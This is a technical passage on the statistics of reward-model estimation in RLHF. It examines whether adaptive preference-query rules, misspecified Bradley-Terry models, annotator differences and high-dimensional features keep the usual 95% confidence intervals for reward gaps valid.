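An analyst who wants 95% coverage over repetitions, not just on average over a prior, can rely on the usual interval if her query rule meets the stability condition. Only some common rules meet it. The table shows what happens to the averaged information under each rule if the features stay fixed and the estimate converges to the truth. A singular matrix has no inverse because some direction has no information.

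| Query rule | Next query | Averaged information |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy D-optimal | Adds most to the determinant | Settles at the D-optimal matrix |
| Mutual information | Should narrow the posterior most | Close to the D-optimal case when the posterior is narrow |
| Closest to 50-50 | Predicted win rate nearest 50% | Becomes singular, with nothing on the size of θ |
| Largest predicted gap | Predicted win rate furthest from 50% | Singular if one pair or one direction dominates |
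| Ensemble disagreement | Models disagree most about the gap | Unknown |
| Dueling bandit | Two responses that both look best | Tends to zero if both converge on one response |
| Successive policies | Two responses from the latest policy | Settles if the policy settles and its responses still vary |
| Chatbot Arena | Interval would shrink most | Settles for a fixed set of chatbots |

### Greedy D-optimal selection

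The theory is most complete for this rule. *One-step ahead adaptive D-optimal design on a finite design space* (Pronzato, 2010) showed that greedy selection from a finite set of queries is asymptotically optimal under some extra conditions on the model. *Asymptotic properties of nonlinear estimates in stochastic models with finite design space* (2009) gives conditions for a normal limit of the MLE in yes-or-no experiments of this kind. Freise and colleagues later dropped the extra conditions for logistic regression, and under their theorem the averaged information settles at the D-optimal matrix.

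With the developer's two query types, for example, the greedy score p(1 − p)x′Ī_n^(−1)x for each type equals 1 divided by that type's share of the queries so far. The rule therefore alternates between worked examples and summaries regardless of how people answer, and the averaged information for each gap tends to half of that gap's p(1 − p). When feature differences overlap, the answers influence which query the rule chooses, but this influence fades as the estimate converges.

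These theorems allow the rule to repeat a query, whereas developers usually label each pair once. If the developer commits to labelling the whole pool, the order of the queries doesn't affect the final dataset, so Hoadley's theorem applies to the complete pool as if there had been no query rule. If she labels only part of the pool, earlier answers still influence which pairs she labels.

Shen and colleagues select whole batches. Searching every possible batch for the largest determinant would take far too long, so they use a linear approximation. They start from the information of the entire pool, I_pool, and calculate how fast the determinant would fall if one pair received slightly less weight. That rate is proportional to

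p̂(1 − p̂) x′ I_pool^(−1) x,

and the batch consists of the pairs with the highest values.

This approximation can exclude common kinds of query. Suppose a pool has 9,900 type 1 pairs and 100 type 2 pairs, all near-ties. Each type 2 pair then scores 99 times as high as a type 1 pair, so a batch of 50 contains only type 2. If every round brings a fresh pool with the same mix, the developer never asks a type 1 query and the limit is singular. A "past-aware" variant adds the information from earlier answers to I_pool. With the same approximation, it would not select type 1 pairs until it had about 9,800 type 2 answers. Feature differences in a real pool vary more gradually, so the effect should be milder.

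Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random, with probabilities proportional to these values. In the example, this gives the two types roughly equal shares. It also gives every pair a known, nonzero selection probability, which the weighted estimators require.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design criteria, applied to the last layer, gave the best and most stable results. They do not prove a normal limit for their loop, which retrains the model after each batch. If the retraining changes the features, the x of every earlier query changes too, and the theorem of Freise and colleagues no longer applies.

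Other batch rules may settle on a different matrix. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* builds its batches from designs with exactly as many distinct queries as parameters, and without an extra condition its averaged information need not reach the D-optimal value. Any fixed invertible limit is enough for the usual interval. But the limit may not be fixed if two batches with different information matrices are exactly tied at the true θ, because noise can then determine which one the rule keeps choosing.

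A developer can also choose which annotator answers a query. Suppose annotator j multiplies every log-odds by a known reliability a_j. The log-odds are then θ′(a_j x), so choosing an annotator rescales the feature difference x. The pool becomes a list of query-annotator combinations, and the theorem of Freise and colleagues covers it. If the reliabilities are unknown, the log-odds contain products of unknown parameters, and the model is no longer an ordinary logistic regression.

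### Mutual-information queries

Merker and colleagues select queries by mutual information, as Biyik and colleagues do. With enough data, this rule nearly coincides with greedy D-optimal selection. Let Σ be the posterior variance matrix of θ. The log-odds of a query then have posterior variance x′Σx, and its win probability has variance of about [p(1 − p)]² x′Σx. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer has second derivative −1/[p(1 − p)], so the expected reduction in entropy is about

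½ · [p(1 − p)]² x′Σx / [p(1 − p)] = ½ p(1 − p) x′Σx.

For large n, Σ is close to Ī_n^(−1)/n, so the score is approximately the greedy D-optimal score divided by 2n. The averaged information should therefore settle at the same matrix as under the greedy D-optimal rule, if the developer computes the posterior accurately.

She usually approximates the posterior with a finite number of samples, and M samples vary in at most M − 1 directions. With 1,000 samples and 4,096 features, the estimated uncertainty is zero in more than 3,000 directions. These directions change from query to query if she draws new samples each time, but if she reuses the samples, the rule can neglect the same directions throughout.

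Merker and colleagues add an explanation to each query, asking the person to attend only to features that earlier demonstrations had left unclear. In their model, the other features then do not affect the answers, so the answers carry no information about the weights of those features. Their posterior still has information from the demonstrations, but the averaged information from the answers alone is singular, and the usual interval does not exist for those weights.

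### Pairs closest to 50-50

Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted win rate is closest to 50%. These pairs have the largest p(1 − p), but they say almost nothing about the size of θ. The information in the direction of θ₀ is

θ₀′ Ī_n(θ₀) θ₀ = (1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(θ₀′x_i)².

If the pool is rich enough, the rule selects pairs with θ̂′x_i = 0, where θ̂ is the estimate at that point. Then |θ₀′x_i| = |(θ₀ − θ̂)′x_i|, which is at most M‖θ̂ − θ₀‖. If the estimate is consistent, this bound goes to zero, so the sum divided by n also goes to zero and the limit is singular. If the estimate isn't consistent, N1 fails. Hoadley's conditions therefore fail in both cases.

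Information about the length of θ keeps growing, but very slowly. Suppose there are two features, θ has length 1, and the pool contains unit-length feature differences in every direction. Information perpendicular to θ grows like n/4, so after i answers the estimate is off in that direction by about 2/√i. The next query then has a squared log-odds of about 4/i and adds about 1/i to the information about length, which totals about log n after n answers. The standard error of the length is about 0.33 after 10,000 answers and still 0.23 after 100 million, while the standard error in the perpendicular direction is 0.02 after 10,000.

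Growth like log n also falls just short of what Lai and Wei's consistency theorem requires. The information about length varies between repetitions too, with a standard deviation of about 60% of its mean at 10,000 answers, by the same approximation. It also depends on the answers, since repetitions with unusually little information tend to overestimate the length. A normal limit may exist if each direction is scaled separately, but it would be a poor guide at practical sample sizes.

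The problem is less severe when the pool is limited and the developer labels each pair once. Suppose the true log-odds in a large pool are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and she labels the 5% closest to zero. Even if the ranking is perfect, the average information about the overall scale of the rewards is 0.0008 per answer, compared with 0.20 for random pairs. After 1,000 answers, the standard error of the scale is at least 110% of its value, compared with 7% for random pairs. Replacing a tenth of the queries with random ones reduces the 110% to about 22% and keeps the limit of the averaged information invertible.

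Adaptive tests of explosives show a similar effect. The Langlie design is meant to keep most tests near the median, where half of the samples explode. *Theory for adaptive designs in regression* (Christensen, Stoltenberg and Hjort, 2023), another version of their paper on adaptive designs, reports how often the design produced a bounded confidence interval for the median. The interval is bounded only if the slope of the response curve, which corresponds to the length of θ, is clearly different from zero. With 50 trials and test limits symmetric around the median, 85% of datasets gave a bounded interval, compared with 99% for a modified design that spreads the tests more widely. With very asymmetric limits, the shares were 43% and 52%.

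Whether this matters depends on the reward gap between the two responses. The interval for two nearly tied responses depends mostly on the well-studied directions, while the interval for two clearly different responses depends on the length of θ. The last step of RLHF also depends on that length, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original model.

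The opposite rule, which Shen and colleagues call maximum difference, picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The most informative pairs for learning about scale alone have log-odds of about 2.4, where one response wins 92% of the time. More lopsided pairs carry less information, and pairs with nearly parallel feature differences reveal little about other directions. If the developer allows repeats from a fixed pool, either rule can end up selecting the same pair forever, and the averaged information then tends to a matrix of rank one.

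### Ensemble disagreement

This rule selects the pair on which an ensemble's predicted gaps differ most. There is little theory for it because those differences depend on how the developer trains the models.

Models that share the same features and differ only in their random starting weights should not disagree, because the logistic log-likelihood is concave and full training takes them all to the same MLE. To create disagreement, she can train each model on a resampled copy of the data. The variance of the predicted gaps is then roughly x′I(θ̂)^(−1)x, which is the greedy D-optimal score without the factor p(1 − p). A pair that one response wins 99% of the time therefore gets the same score as a near-tie with the same x, although its answer carries about 1/25 as much information. The proof of Freise and colleagues relies on each query increasing the determinant as much as possible, so it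 does not directly apply to this rule.

A small ensemble also covers few directions, since five models differ in at most four of the 4,096 dimensions of the weight space. In a full network, the models learn different features, and their disagreement need not shrink at the rate the information matrix implies. The developer therefore has to check by simulation whether the information settles.

### Rules that converge on the best responses

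A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which each choice is a pair of responses and the outcome is which of the two wins. The usual aim is low regret, which is summed over both responses in every pair. Good rules therefore end up comparing responses that are both nearly the best. If there is only one best response, the two feature vectors approach each other, so their difference x and the information per query both shrink to zero.

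For example, suppose the feature vectors of the available responses fill the unit sphere and θ has length r. The best response is θ/r, and a response with shortfall s lies at a squared distance of exactly 2s/r from it. The squared length of a feature difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared distances. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the total information in any direction is at most

(total regret) / r.

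Lower regret means wider confidence intervals. For example, if r = 1 and the total regret after 10,000 comparisons is 200, no direction has information above 200, so each weight has a standard error of at least 0.07.

This alone does not rule out a normal limit. The results for UCB show that one can still hold, provided the information grows in nearly the same way in every repetition. But when several distinct responses tie for best, noise may determine which of them the rule keeps comparing.

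Pronzato (2000), in *Adaptive optimization and D-optimum experimental design*, studied a rule that balances the two aims. It adds a bonus to the estimated objective at points where the estimate is still poor, then picks the point with the highest total. The paper gives conditions under which least-squares estimates remain strongly consistent. It assumes noisy measurements of the objective, not comparisons, but a developer could add a similar bonus to a dueling rule.

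### Responses from successive policies

In online RLHF, the latest policy generates the responses. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) designed a sampling scheme for this setting. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, where π and π_ref are the probabilities of a response under the current policy and the original model, and β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model.

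In half of the queries, both responses come from the current policy. In the other half, one comes from a version of the policy tilted towards high rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low rewards. In the exact form of the scheme, this mixture multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor proportional to 1/[p̂(1 − p̂)]. Lopsided pairs carry less information, but the scheme queries them more often by the same factor. If the fitted rewards are correct, the two effects cancel, and the averaged information is proportional to the covariance of the features among the policy's own responses.

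Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate has a normal limit, but only for pairs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Their experiments as a whole do not meet this condition, because the policy changes between rounds or at every training step. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used another reward model in place of human annotators. The table compares their scheme with ordinary sampling from the current policy. The objective is the reward minus β = 0.1 times the divergence from the original model, and higher is better.

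| Setting | Sampling | Reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers each round | Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| New answers each round | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| New answers each step | Ordinary | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| New answers each step | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

In the first setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. These results measure the policy's quality, not the coverage of an interval.

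Whether the information settles depends on how sharply the policy reacts to small changes in the estimated rewards. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref · exp(reward/β).

The policy that generates the queries is a smooth function of the rewards, so as the reward estimate converges, the policy and the distribution of later queries converge too. The limit of the averaged information is invertible if the final policy's responses still vary in every direction. This holds even for near-ties and for a small number of rounds, as long as the number of queries in every round grows.

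The value of β determines how much data this takes. Suppose two responses have the same true reward and the original model writes them equally often. With β = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 for their reward gap, the policy writes the first response anywhere from about 12% to 88% of the time across typical repetitions. With a standard error of 0.01, which takes 100 times as many answers, the range is 45% to 55%. The information therefore starts to settle once the standard errors are small compared with β. Without the penalty, the policy would always write the response with the higher estimated reward, and near-ties would cause the same problem as in bandits.

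This argument assumes that training reaches the best policy for the estimated rewards. But developers stop training early, and random differences between runs may produce different policies from the same answers.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the public ranking site, compares a limited number of chatbots. To simplify, suppose the site estimates each pair's win rate separately and one vote on a pair has standard deviation σ. After m votes the standard error is σ/√m, and another vote reduces it by about σ/(2m^(3/2)). The site samples pairs in proportion to this reduction, so a pair that has fallen behind in votes soon catches up. In the long run, each pair's share of the votes is proportional to σ^(2/5).

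The shares are therefore fixed numbers and vary little between pairs. A pair in which one chatbot wins 90% of the time has a σ of 0.3 and receives only 18% fewer votes than an evenly matched pair, which has a σ of 0.5. No pair stops receiving votes, so the averaged information should settle at an invertible matrix. This sampling rule gives much less reason to doubt the interval than one that drops a pair once its result is clear.

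The argument applies only while the set of chatbots is fixed. If the site retires a chatbot because its score looks low, the error from a run of unlucky votes can become permanent, as in the 800-query rule. No sampling rule can prevent errors from selective reporting. If a company publishes only the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, that version's interval lies entirely above its true score about 22% of the time, assuming the ten estimates are independent. A simulation of the site's sampling alone would miss both problems.

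### Two checks for a developer

The first check is to track the smallest eigenvalue of the total information as answers come in. If the averaged information has an invertible limit, doubling the number of answers eventually doubles this eigenvalue. In the 50-50 example, going from 5,000 to 10,000 answers raises it by only about 8%. An overconfident model makes p(1 − p) too small, so the developer should also track Σ x_i x_i′, which doesn't depend on the fitted win rates.

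Some directions have zero information under every query rule. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that comparisons identify only the parts of θ that affect reward differences. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. The developer should remove such directions first, or track the standard error of the reward gap she wants to report. Comparing responses to different prompts can provide information about prompt-only features, and Shen and colleagues found that such comparisons made labelling considerably more efficient.

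A growing eigenvalue is good evidence of consistency. *Strong consistency of maximum quasi-likelihood estimators in generalized linear models* (Chen, Hu and Ying, 1999) extended results like Lai and Wei's to the family that includes logistic regression, for both fixed and adaptive designs. But a single run cannot show whether the information would settle at the same value in another run. Under ε-greedy with two tied arms, the averaged information can look steady within each run while its distribution across runs has two separate peaks.

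The second check therefore uses the same kind of simulation as the test of Laplace intervals, but treats the fitted θ̂ as the truth. The developer runs it several hundred times. Besides coverage, she records the final information and the standard error of the reward gap in each run, and compares both across runs.

If the standard errors are nearly the same in every run, the information has probably settled. If they vary, the developer should compare the standardised errors in runs with high and low information. Similar, roughly normal distributions suggest that the variation is harmless. Under the 800-query rule, by contrast, when the gap is zero, the interval misses it in every run with the larger standard error. This comparison helps because coverage is hard to measure precisely. An estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points with 200 runs and 0.7 even with 1,000.

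The simulation can mislead when the true parameter is near a point where the query rule changes its behaviour. Suppose the true gap is zero but the estimate is 0.2. Simulating the 800-query rule at 0.2 gives a miss rate of 5.0%, although the true rate is 8.3%. The developer should repeat the simulation at several gaps within the plausible range, including zero, and judge the interval by the highest miss rate.

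An estimate of θ with the wrong length causes a different error. After 50-50 sampling, the fitted θ could easily be twice as long as the true one. A response that really wins 60% of the time would then win 69% of the time in the simulation, so the simulated answers would be more consistent than the real ones. Running the simulation with shorter and longer versions of θ̂ shows how much this error matters.

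Shortcuts can also hide the dependence of later queries on earlier answers, which the simulation should reveal. With frozen features and a fixed pool of responses, simulated answers cannot change the network or the policy. Those changes are the main way answers affect later queries in online RLHF, so at least a few runs should include the retraining. Even a complete simulation generates its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot detect errors caused by people answering differently from the model.

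## Whether there is a fixed parameter for the interval to cover

An interval can have 95% coverage only if there is a true value that stays the same in every repetition of the data collection. If people do not answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting θ depends on which queries the developer asks, so an adaptive rule for choosing them can make θ vary between repetitions. Large networks also have no single best-fitting θ, because many settings of their weights produce exactly the same rewards.

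### When the preference model is wrong

Suppose the only feature is the number of worked examples in a response. When two responses differ by one worked example (x = 1), the one with more examples wins 70% of the time. When they differ by two (x = 2), it wins 75% of the time. The true log-odds are 0.847 and 1.099, but in the model they are θ and 2θ. No θ fits both win rates, because the second extra example adds much less to the log-odds than the first.

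If the developer asks only x = 1 queries, the MLE tends to 0.847. If she asks only x = 2 queries, it tends to 1.099/2, or 0.549. If a share w of the queries have x = 1, the limit solves

w(0.7 − σ(θ)) + 2(1 − w)(0.75 − σ(2θ)) = 0.

Statisticians call the solution the pseudo-true parameter, the value that fits best for a given mix of queries.

| Share of x = 1 queries | Pseudo-true θ | Predicted win rate, one example (true 70%) | Predicted win rate, two examples (true 75%) |
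|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.847 | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 0.771 | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 50% | 0.619 | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 0.559 | 63.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.549 | 63.4% | 75.0% |

Greedy D-optimal selection would choose only x = 2 queries, because they carry more information. A rule that picks the pair closest to 50-50 would choose only x = 1 queries. After 1,000 answers, the usual interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.62 under the first rule and from about 0.71 to 0.98 under the second. Each interval is valid for the pseudo-true parameter of its own query mix but can be badly wrong about other queries. The D-optimal interval implies that one extra worked example wins between 62% and 65% of the time, when the true figure is 70%.

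The problem is worse if the mix is random. Suppose early noise determines whether 90% or 10% of the queries have x = 1, with equal probability. With 10,000 answers, the interval is typically close to 0.73–0.81 in one case and 0.54–0.58 in the other. These ranges do not overlap, so whichever number the developer regards as the truth, the interval misses it in at least about half of all repetitions.

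A wrong model can also cause this kind of instability. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2026) study rules that choose an action after seeing each case's features. They show that LinUCB, a widely used rule that combines a linear model with upper confidence bounds, may never settle if the linear model is wrong. In their numerical examples, some rules oscillate and others have several possible limits. The proof that greedy D-optimal selection settles doesn't rule out such instability under a wrong model, because it relies on the MLE converging to a true θ₀.

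### Why the sandwich variance is not enough

At 0.619, the pseudo-true parameter for an equal mix, the average score contribution is 0.05 for an x = 1 query and −0.05 for an x = 2 query. The two cancel if she asks both types equally often. If an adaptive rule picks x = 1 with probability q_i given the past, then

E[s_i | past] = 0.05q_i − 0.05(1 − q_i) = 0.1(q_i − ½).

The score terms are therefore martingale differences only if q_i is always ½. Otherwise, the score can drift in proportion to n, while its noise grows only like √n. With 10,000 answers, the noise has a standard deviation of about 69. If 57% of the queries have x = 1 instead of 50%, the drift adds 70 to the score and moves the estimate by about one standard error.

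Statisticians who doubt a model often replace the inverse information with the sandwich variance,

A^(−1) B A^(−1),

where A is the curvature of the log-likelihood and B is the sum of the squared score terms, both at θ̂. The usual interval assumes that A and B are nearly equal, which follows from Hoadley's condition N5 but can fail when the model is wrong. For queries drawn independently from a fixed mix, the sandwich variance gives valid intervals for the pseudo-true parameter of that mix, as Halbert White showed in 1982.

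In this example, with 10,000 answers drawn from an equal mix, the sandwich variance raises the standard error only from 0.0147 to 0.0150. The centre of the interval can lie anywhere from 0.549 to 0.847, depending on the queries. The sandwich variance corrects the standard error, but it doesn't move the centre to a value the developer has chosen.

### Choosing the target in advance

*Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2025) keeps the target parameter constant by defining it under a fixed distribution of queries. If the developer chooses equal shares of x = 1 and x = 2, her target is 0.619 regardless of which queries she asks.

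This choice can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the average outcome at dose a is 6a² and the analyst fits a straight line. The best line has slope 3 if the doses are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and slope 9.6 if they are spread from 0.6 to 1. (The paper prints 4 and 15, which do not follow from this set-up.)

To estimate the chosen target, the developer has to weight each answer by r(x)/q_i(x), the target probability of the query divided by the probability with which her rule picked it. The average score is then

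Σ_x q_i(x) · [r(x)/q_i(x)] · m(x) = Σ_x r(x)m(x) = 0,

where m(x) is the average score contribution of query x at the target parameter. If the model is correct, every m(x) is zero and she can use any weights that she knows before the answer arrives. This is why Zhang and colleagues could use the square root of r/q to stabilise the variance. If the model is wrong, the square root leaves some of the drift in place. With q = 0.9 for x = 1, the estimate tends to 0.771 without weights, 0.693 with square-root weights and 0.619 with full weights.

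With full weights, the variance of the score depends on q, which is the problem the square root solved. In the example, one answer contributes a variance of 0.48 if q = 0.5, 1.94 if q = 0.9 and 0.74 if q = 0.1. Leiner and colleagues therefore also divide each weighted score term by its standard deviation given the past. The developer can calculate this standard deviation before the rule draws the next query, so both query types get the same factor and the mean stays at zero. Leiner and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate, suitably scaled, has a normal limit even if the query probabilities never settle.

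This approach makes the estimate less precise. If q is 0.9 throughout, the standard error after 10,000 answers is 0.030, twice what it would be if the developer asked both types equally often. She also has to know every query probability, keep them all above some fixed level, and estimate the variance at each step. The variance estimate needs a separate, flexible model of the answers and a sample of prompts that did not influence the queries. For yes-or-no answers, one model of the win probability is enough, because y² = y.

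Leiner and colleagues tested the method on data from a study of knee osteoarthritis, to which they added artificial treatments. Several treatments were equally good, so there was no single best one for the selection rules to settle on. The nominal coverage was 80%. Ordinary inverse-probability weighting with a sandwich variance had too little coverage under every adaptive rule and adequate coverage only when each treatment had the same fixed probability. The new method had correct coverage both with an external sample of patients and when they split the experimental data instead, but splitting made the intervals noticeably wider. The working model had one parameter per treatment and ignored the patients' characteristics, so these experiments test a fairly simple kind of misspecification.

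Guo and Xu use the same full weights but keep the sandwich variance. This requires the inverse query probabilities to stabilize after suitable scaling, but the developer needs no external sample or variance model, and the probability of some queries may shrink towards zero. They recommend rules that respond smoothly to the estimates, such as Boltzmann sampling at a sufficiently high temperature, which chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/temperature). The ideal policy in RLHF has a similar form, with the penalty strength β as the temperature. However, neither method directly covers online RLHF, where the policy keeps generating new responses, and nor do the square-root weights.

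An older approach leaves the estimate unweighted and calculates its bias. Sinha and Wiens, in *Asymptotics for Robust Sequential Designs in Misspecified Regression Models*, define the target by giving equal weight to every point the experimenter could measure. To first order, the bias of least squares is M^(−1)b, where M is the information matrix without the noise variance and b adds up the model's errors at the points used. In the preference example with x = 1 queries alone, this approximation gives a bias of 0.050/0.228, or 0.22, which puts the estimate at 0.84, close to the exact 0.847. Their sequential rule picks the next point to reduce the estimated squared error, including the squared bias.

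Sinha and Wiens's normal limit requires the model's errors to shrink like 1/√n, so that bias and standard error stay comparable in size. It also requires the dependence between distant observations to fade, which they call their most contentious condition. In 1,000 simulations of a wrong model with 65 observations, the standardised errors had standard deviations of 1.03 and 1.00 at two test points, where theory predicted 1.02. With noise that varied between points, the standard deviations were 1.20 and 1.21. They conclude that experimenters may safely ignore the sequential design in standard normal-theory inference. But they subtracted the bias before standardising, and a developer could do that only with a good estimate of how wrong her model is.

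### Annotators who differ

Differences between annotators can make the preference model wrong even if every reward is linear. Suppose 48% of the answers in the worked-example data are coin tosses, and the rest follow a Bradley-Terry model in which each worked example adds 2.06 to the reward. The overall win rates are again 70% and 75%, so careless annotators explain the data as well as a second example that is worth less than the first. But the reward gap among careful annotators is more than twice any of the pseudo-true values in the table.

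In their 2025 paper on heterogeneous feedback, Liu and colleagues model such differences directly. The log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to another equal the reward gap between the two multiplied by the annotator's reliability. Reliability is a linear function of traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, and it can be negative for annotators who tend to prefer the worse response. Part of the function has a known coefficient, because otherwise doubling all rewards and halving all reliabilities would leave every win probability unchanged.

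The log-likelihood is not concave in rewards and reliabilities together, so they update the two in turn by gradient descent. Their theorem states that, from a good enough starting point and with enough steps, the estimates have the same normal limit as the MLE. The variance of the reward weights is the inverse of

I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ^(−1) I_γθ,

where γ contains the unknown coefficients of the reliability function. The subtracted term accounts for having to estimate reliability too. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals for the rewards of four particular responses had coverage between 91.7% and 94.3% with 200 samples, and between 94.9% and 95.3% with 600.

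The theorem assumes independent samples from one distribution, which excludes adaptive queries. The paper's own application also fits this assumption poorly. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from several language models. Liu and colleagues turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, about 28 per person. Scoring four responses to one prompt produces six comparisons, but they aren't independent, because someone who scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C.

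Repeated answers from one person matter most for the reliability coefficients, because a person's traits are the same in all of her answers. The reported interval for being aged 55 to 64 runs from 0.277 to 0.289. If the score terms of one person's 28 answers had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about 2.35 times as large as under independence, and the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide.

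With an adaptive rule, repeated answers from the same person can also shift the estimate. Suppose half of all annotators choose A over B 75% of the time and the other half 35% of the time, so the overall win rate is 55%. A person who has chosen A once will choose it again with probability 62%. If the developer asks for a second answer only from people who chose A, the pooled win rate tends to 57.6%, and the estimated reward gap is 0.31 instead of 0.20. Given the past, the score terms no longer have mean zero, because a person's earlier answers help predict the next one. The developer can prevent this by fixing each person's list of queries before that person starts and adapting only between people, and should then calculate the variance from each person's total score.

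### Networks whose weights have no single true value

The information matrix of a large network is typically singular because different weights can give the same win probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison, as Liu and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, leaves every reward unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves every reward unchanged if the unit is a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The answers carry no information about this scaling, so Hoadley's requirement of a positive definite limit fails whatever queries the developer asks. An interval for one of these weights has no single true value to contain.

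When a developer trains the whole network, the answer y_i influences the features x_i. Training may adjust the features partly to fit the noise in that answer, and then (y_i − p_i)x_i need not have mean zero. The developer can avoid this by training the features on one set of answers, freezing them, and fitting only the last layer to new answers. Given the first set, the features of any response are then fixed, as in a two-stage design with a pilot.

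Regularisation pulls the estimates towards zero, as a normal prior does. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.4 and the developer has 400 answers. If she adds a penalty of 16θ² to the negative log-likelihood, the estimates centre on about 0.3. An interval with the unpenalised standard error misses the true gap about 10% of the time. If she adds the penalty's curvature to the information, the interval becomes narrower and misses about 17% of the time.

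Early stopping also shrinks the estimates, but unevenly. When gradient descent starts at zero, the weights move quickly in directions with a lot of information and slowly in the others. By the time they have covered 99% of the distance to the MLE in one direction, they have covered only about 4.5% in a direction with a hundredth of the information. The reward gaps with the least data therefore stay closest to their starting values, and the usual formula doesn't account for this.

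### Many features and too few answers

Freezing the features makes the log-likelihood concave again, but the last layer can still have thousands of weights. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, studied what happens when the number of features p is a sizeable fraction of the number of answers n. They simulated 4,000 independent observations with 800 independent normal features. The model was correctly specified, and the true log-odds had a variance of 5.

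The MLE overstated the coefficients by a factor of about 1.5. A true log-odds of 1, or a 73% win rate, would become about 1.5, or 82%. For coefficients whose true value was zero, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the inverse Fisher information gives 2.66. An interval based on 2.66 would cover zero only about 73% of the time. Standard software gives larger standard errors because it computes the information at the inflated estimates, but for the coefficient examined they stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 repetitions. A likelihood-ratio test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected a true hypothesis 10.8% of the time.

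The bias arises because the MLE uses the extra features to fit noise in the answers, which makes the fitted preferences look more certain than they are. With one feature for every ten answers, the estimates were still about 17% too large. According to earlier results that Sur and Candès cite, the classical normal approximation holds if p²/n goes to zero. With 4,096 features, p²/n is still 1 at about 16.8 million answers.

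The PRISM application used p = 2,048 frozen features and n ≈ 33,800 training comparisons. That is about 16 comparisons per feature, but p²/n is about 124. The theorem behind its intervals, like Hoadley's, assumes that p stays fixed as n grows, so it provides little information about the intervals' coverage at this size.

Analysts can correct the intervals when the observations are independent. In Sur and Candès's theory, the bias and the extra variance depend only on p/n and the overall variance of the log-odds. Analysts can estimate the variance of the log-odds from how easily subsamples separate into wins and losses. The corrected likelihood-ratio test rejected a true hypothesis 5.0% of the time with one feature for every ten answers. *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2022) extends the theory to correlated normal features,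 and *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues) provides a faster way to apply the correction. These results do not apply to adaptively chosen queries, because an adaptive rule gives the selected features a different distribution and makes them depend on earlier answers.

With few enough answers, some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, so the MLE does not exist. If people choose at random, this becomes likely with fewer than two answers per feature, or about 8,200 answers for 4,096 features. The threshold is higher when the answers reflect real preferences.

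The usual interval becomes unreliable even before the answers separate completely. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* credits Hauck and Donner with showing that the Wald statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is unreliable when the signal is strong. If A wins 360 of 400 comparisons with B, the estimated gap is 13.2 standard errors from zero, but if A wins 399, it is only 6.0, although the evidence that people prefer A is stronger. The standard error grows faster than the estimate because near-certain answers add almost no information.

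Likelihood ratios cope better with strong preferences. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, give a confidence set for any fixed list of queries with independent answers. The set consists of every θ whose log-likelihood is within

d log(en/d) + log(1/α)

of the maximum, where d is the number of features. It is valid at every sample size, for every true θ, and even if the MLE does not exist. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the allowed drop is 82, compared with 9.2 for the usual ellipsoid and 93 for the set of Lee and colleagues with B = 1, which also covers adaptive queries.

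Chardon and colleagues prove that for three or more features, some fixed lists require a drop of this order. Much of the width of these general-purpose sets therefore comes from covering unfavourable query lists and strong preferences, even without adaptivity. For independent normal features, a drop of order d + log(1/α) is enough. If θ is also zero, the classical chi-squared approximation for the whole parameter vector works when d^(3/2)/n goes to zero and fails otherwise. For 4,096 features, d^(3/2)/n equals 1 at about 262,000 answers.

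A developer can reduce the number of features by projecting them onto, say, 50 directions chosen from separate data. With 40,000 answers, p²/n is then about 0.06, so the high-dimensional bias is smaller. But 50 features describe people's preferences less well than 4,096, so the model is more misspecified and the pseudo-true parameter depends more on the query mix.

### Intervals for reward differences

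The reward gap between two specific responses to the same prompt is a better target than any single weight, because rescaling or reordering the hidden units doesn't change it and a constant added to every reward cancels. The gap can also have a fixed value when the individual weights do not. Suppose every response with a worked example is also 100 words longer, so that x = (1, 1)′ on every query. The answers then determine θ₁ + θ₂ but neither weight separately. The developer can still give an interval for the gap between two responses when one has a worked example and is 100 words longer, but not for the value of a worked example at equal length. In general, c′θ is identifiable if c is a linear combination of the feature differences she has asked about.

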